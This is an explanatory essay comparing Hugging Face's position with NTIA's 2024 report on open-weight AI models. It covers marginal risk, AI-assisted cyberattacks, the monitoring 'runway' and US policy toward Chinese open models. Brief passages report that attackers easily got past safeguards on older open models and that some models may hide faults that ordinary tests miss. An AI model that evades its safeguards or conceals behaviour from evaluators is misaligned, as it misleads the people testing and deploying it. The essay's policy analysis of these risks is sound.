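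This is good evidence that one release added little risk, although OpenAI was assessing its own product. But it's a poor rule for a long series of releases, because if each developer compares its model only with the best open model so far, each release can seem to add little risk while the total risk grows large. Kapoor and colleagues avoided this problem by using the risk in a world without open models as their baseline.

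The total is growing quickly in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, reported a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3. A closed provider that puts safeguards around a new hacking ability may therefore have only about half a year before people can get a similar ability from an open model.

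Attackers are already using open models. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The attackers combined software designed for testing defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that the safeguards on older open models such as DeepSeek's were easy to overcome.

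The warning makes one part of the 2024 analysis by Kapoor and colleagues out of date, since they had seen no evidence that attackers were successfully using open models to find flaws, but it fits other parts better. The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and that ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also said that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. In terms of Hugging Face's conditions, AI had made attacks cheaper and faster but had not created a new kind of attack.

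Criminals got access to closed models through the resellers even though the weights were private, and a reseller makes it harder for the provider to know who is using its models. This supports Hugging Face's view that rules should cover harmful uses of open and closed models alike. Neither Johnson nor Martin reports how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access. If most used resold access, restricting open weights would have prevented few of them. But if closed providers shut the resellers out, attackers will have more reason to switch to open models, and open weights will add more risk than they do now.

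## What did the NTIA conclude, and where did it differ from Hugging Face?

The second consultation led to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published on 30 July 2024, four months after comments closed. The agency advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now, monitor the risks, and keep the option of restricting some future models. This was a good outcome for Hugging Face. But NTIA also left open the possibility of measures that would apply directly to hosting platforms, and it was less confident than the company that open weights make the AI market more competitive.

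### What counted as a marginal risk

NTIA built its analysis around marginal risk and applied the same test to benefits. To count, a risk had to meet three conditions:

1. It is greater for dual-use foundation models with open weights than for those with closed weights.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, such as search engines, or for AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
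3. It comes from future releases, over and above the weights that people can already download.

The third condition matters mainly when the government is considering a ban, since a ban can do little about weights already in circulation. But like OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open models, the condition could let the total risk grow in small steps. NTIA partly guarded against this by adding that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

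The second condition fits badly with NTIA's firmest finding, that open models increase the marginal risk of NCII and child sexual abuse material because they make it easy to produce in large amounts. NTIA's main example, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, has only 860 million parameters, and the agency knew of no open image generator with more than 10 billion. Read strictly, the second condition excludes any harm that smaller models cause equally well. NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from models below the size limit. Restrictions on dual-use foundation models would therefore miss this harm.

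NTIA was less sure about other risks. It wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. That judgement was soon outdated, since by 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out such help from Claude Opus 4. NTIA found the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, but thought phishing and similar deception might be the most significant part of it in the near term. Hugging Face's conditions suggest the opposite about phishing.

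### Three options

NTIA weighed three policies:

| Policy | What it could involve | Main argument for it | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict open weights | Bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release | Keeps dangerous abilities from criminals and hostile states | Hinders safety research; other countries could still publish weights; may violate the right to free speech |
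| Monitor and prepare | Testing models, tracking signs of risk, hiring experts | Allows targeted action while people keep the benefits | Costs the government and companies money; disclosures could expose trade secrets |
| Accept or promote openness | Leaving risks to industry, or supporting open models with subsidies and government purchasing | Puts the least burden on developers | The government would learn less about the risks and be less able to respond |

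NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models but not restrict them for now. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. This leaves open release as the default, because NTIA wanted the government to intervene only where the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit. It also argued that a ban would cut off much of the research that could show whether restrictions are warranted.

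NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after the model's release, when a restriction would achieve little.

NTIA quoted commenters who disagreed about open release. Databricks, a data and AI company, wanted to allow it even for the most advanced models. Anthony Barrett wanted developers to release models in stages and publish the weights only after a period of limited access had revealed no substantial harm. OpenAI pointed out that it had worked with Microsoft to stop state-backed hackers from misusing its models, which would have been impossible if the hackers had had the weights. NTIA also drew the opposite lesson from this case, because the hackers had used closed models even though open ones were available.

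The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security took a position close to NTIA's. It did not yet ask for export controls but wanted the government to have them ready in case open models became dangerous in biology. It cited Evo, a biological model with about 7 billion parameters. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone fine-tuned it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans. Those viruses are not known to cause disease, but the case shows that outsiders can add knowledge that a developer left out.

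### How the monitoring was meant to work

NTIA proposed a cycle of collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it. Much of the evidence would come from closed models. Open models tend to catch up with closed ones, so a test of the best closed model today shows roughly what anyone will be able to download later. NTIA called the time before open models catch up the "policymaking runway".

Suppose that in January a closed model becomes able to find serious software flaws on its own, and that an open model can do the same by October. The government then has nine months to detect the ability, judge the danger and decide whether to prevent the release of such weights.

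Commenters gave NTIA very different estimates of this lag. The Center for AI Policy put it at about 18 months and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which develops open models, calculated that the lag had shrunk from about 28 months for GPT-2 to about eight for GPT-3.5. Meta said no general estimate was possible, and Hugging Face said only that timelines vary with a model's usefulness and cost. The UK AI Security Institute's recent figure for cyber abilities, four to seven months, is at or below the bottom of that range. An agency would struggle to test a model, take legal advice and issue a rule in that time, so it would have to work out its responses in advance.

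NTIA therefore wanted the government to keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones, each with indicators to watch, thresholds and possible responses. In an appendix, it gave the example of the risk that AI helps more people make a weapon. One axis of a grid shows how much training someone would need to succeed with a model's help, and the other shows how hard the materials are to get.

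In one cell of the grid, a person with a specialised master's degree can succeed with materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions. The responsible agency would then consider restricting either the materials or certain classes of model, both open and closed. If the materials were already heavily regulated, the agency would take no action for the same level of training. But if an average person could succeed even with heavily regulated materials, the agency's only option in the grid would be to restrict the models. NTIA meant the grid to illustrate the method and left the real thresholds to specialists.

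Many possible responses to these risks don't involve weights. NTIA mentioned better phishing filters and content moderation, and thought the most effective measures would often target how people use models. It also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks.

### Where Hugging Face and NTIA agreed

Hugging Face and the NTIA were both concerned about non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and both doubted that size alone is a good measure of danger, since small models can do serious harm. The NTIA added that thresholds go out of date. For example, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks, although only the Llama 2 model was large enough to meet the definition in Biden's executive order. The NTIA listed ten factors to consider, including the training data, the range of tasks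 a model can perform and the number of people who use it. It kept training compute as a rough first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

They also agreed that auditors benefit from having the weights. NTIA called access to them "necessary for most useful testing", though not sufficient for the most thorough kind. However, the research organisation RAND told the agency that controlled access could provide many of the benefits of open weights with less risk.

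### Where they disagreed

NTIA was more willing than Hugging Face to impose requirements. In its answers on documentation, Hugging Face recommended that developers keep their information up to date and disclose biases and vulnerabilities as they find them. It encouraged organisations to keep an inventory of the open systems they use. NTIA wanted the government, where it has the authority, to require audits of certain closed models, especially those more capable than any open model. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights.

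This difference is smaller than it looks, because in 2023 Hugging Face opposed deploying unevaluated models commercially, and the compulsory audits the NTIA described would apply to closed models.

The measures NTIA held in reserve would affect Hugging Face more directly. NTIA wrote that if the government restricted a class of weights, it could require hosting platforms to remove them or offer them only in select cases. Hugging Face had described moderation as something platforms do under their own content rules, and wanted public policy to target harmful uses. Under NTIA's approach, hosting a model could become illegal because of what the model can do, even if nobody has misused it. That is easier to justify for a model that could help with a biological weapon than for most others, because waiting for the first misuse could be disastrous.

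Hugging Face and NTIA also disagreed about how much open weights would help hostile governments. Hugging Face thought states could pose a threat without them and would probably prefer to build their own models. NTIA feared that such states would save the cost of training, adapt American models for military use and so undercut American controls on chip exports. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told the agency that leading Chinese laboratories had already trained models using the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama. But NTIA did not know how much this helped China compared with China's own research.

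### Do open weights reduce market concentration?

Hugging Face based its case for the economic benefits of openness on *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Hoffmann and colleagues. The paper estimated the supply-side value of widely used open-source software, which is the cost of writing it once, at about $4 billion. It put the demand-side value, which is roughly what it would cost if every company that uses the software had to write its own version, at $8.8 trillion. Hugging Face concluded that investment in open technology pays off more than a thousandfold elsewhere in the economy.

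This is a generous reading. The ratio is large mainly because many companies use the same code, and some would otherwise have bought a commercial product or done without. The ratio is also for ordinary software. AI models are more expensive to run, so free weights save users a smaller share of the total cost.

NTIA cited the same study for its statement that open source had added trillions to the global economy, but it was more cautious about competition. A few companies came to dominate technology while open-source software spread, and something similar could happen with AI. NTIA thought that open weights were unlikely to have much effect on the market for the most advanced models, because developing them takes so much computing power. Meta expected to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024 alone, while the proposed budget for a national computing resource for researchers was $2.6 billion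 over six years. NTIA warned that open weights could make the market look more competitive than it is. A company might also give a model away to win users and charge for licences later.

Hugging Face and NTIA were closer on the market for products built with AI. NTIA agreed that open weights let small companies offer such products without paying to train a model or depending on a provider that might cut them off. Hugging Face also expected high-quality data to be the next source of monopoly power, and argued that a company that runs an open model itself can keep its data away from the big AI providers. NTIA accepted that this gives companies more control over sensitive data, but said the effect on market concentration needed more study.

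### How much did Hugging Face influence the result?

NTIA cited Hugging Face's comment in eight of its 286 endnotes. Four of these concern benefits: finding biases, running models on cheaper hardware, reproducing research, and innovation in general. The other four concern how weights spread, how long open models take to catch up, the degrees of openness, and the company's view that the risks resemble those of other software. NTIA used none of the eight to support its recommendations. Hugging Face is also missing from the endnote that lists 17 commenters in favour of a marginal-risk analysis, perhaps because the company had barely used the term.

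Research by Hugging Face's staff may have mattered more. In more than a dozen endnotes, NTIA cited Kapoor and colleagues, including Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite. It quoted their definition of marginal risk and cited their work for its conclusion on NCII. It also cited Irene Solaiman's paper on degrees of openness. Still, Jernite was one of 25 authors, and so many commenters wanted a marginal-risk analysis that NTIA would probably have chosen one without Hugging Face.

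### US policy since the report

Less than six months after NTIA published its report, President Trump rescinded the order that had commissioned it. In March 2025, Hugging Face sent the new administration recommendations for a national AI Action Plan, again presenting open models as a foundation for innovation and security. In the plan, published that July, the administration encouraged open-source and open-weight AI and left the decision to release a model to its developer. It also asked NTIA to help bring open models to small and medium-sized businesses. The plan is closest to the third of NTIA's options, which NTIA had not recommended.

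Some of the monitoring NTIA wanted exists. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models, including Chinese open-weight ones. Trump's 2026 order also provides for voluntary examinations before release. But no agency appears to have published the list of risks, thresholds and prepared responses that NTIA wanted.

The main worry in Washington has since changed. In 2024, NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, and it worried that China would use them. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could match Chinese models at the price and performance customers wanted.

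The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owned the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies had used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared the trend to the spread of cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and warned that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

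The House Homeland Security Committee attributed the models' popularity to cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best models. That supports Hugging Face's claim that open weights give companies a real alternative to the big providers. But the committee also believed that China was deliberately using open release to make other countries dependent and had begun to make money from it. NTIA had warned of a very similar strategy.

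The committee also raised the security concern that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect, whereas Hugging Face and NTIA mostly discussed misuse. Open weights help to some extent, because a company can inspect the model and run it without sending data to China, but the inspection could miss a hidden fault.

The chairmen want the government to support American open models, find out which Chinese ones are in use, and keep the Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A bill that advanced in Congress in September also aims to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). These measures would affect who uses the weights, since American law can't easily stop a Chinese company from publishing them. But American law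 can apply to a hosting platform with offices in New York, so Hugging Face could still face the duties that NTIA kept as a future option.
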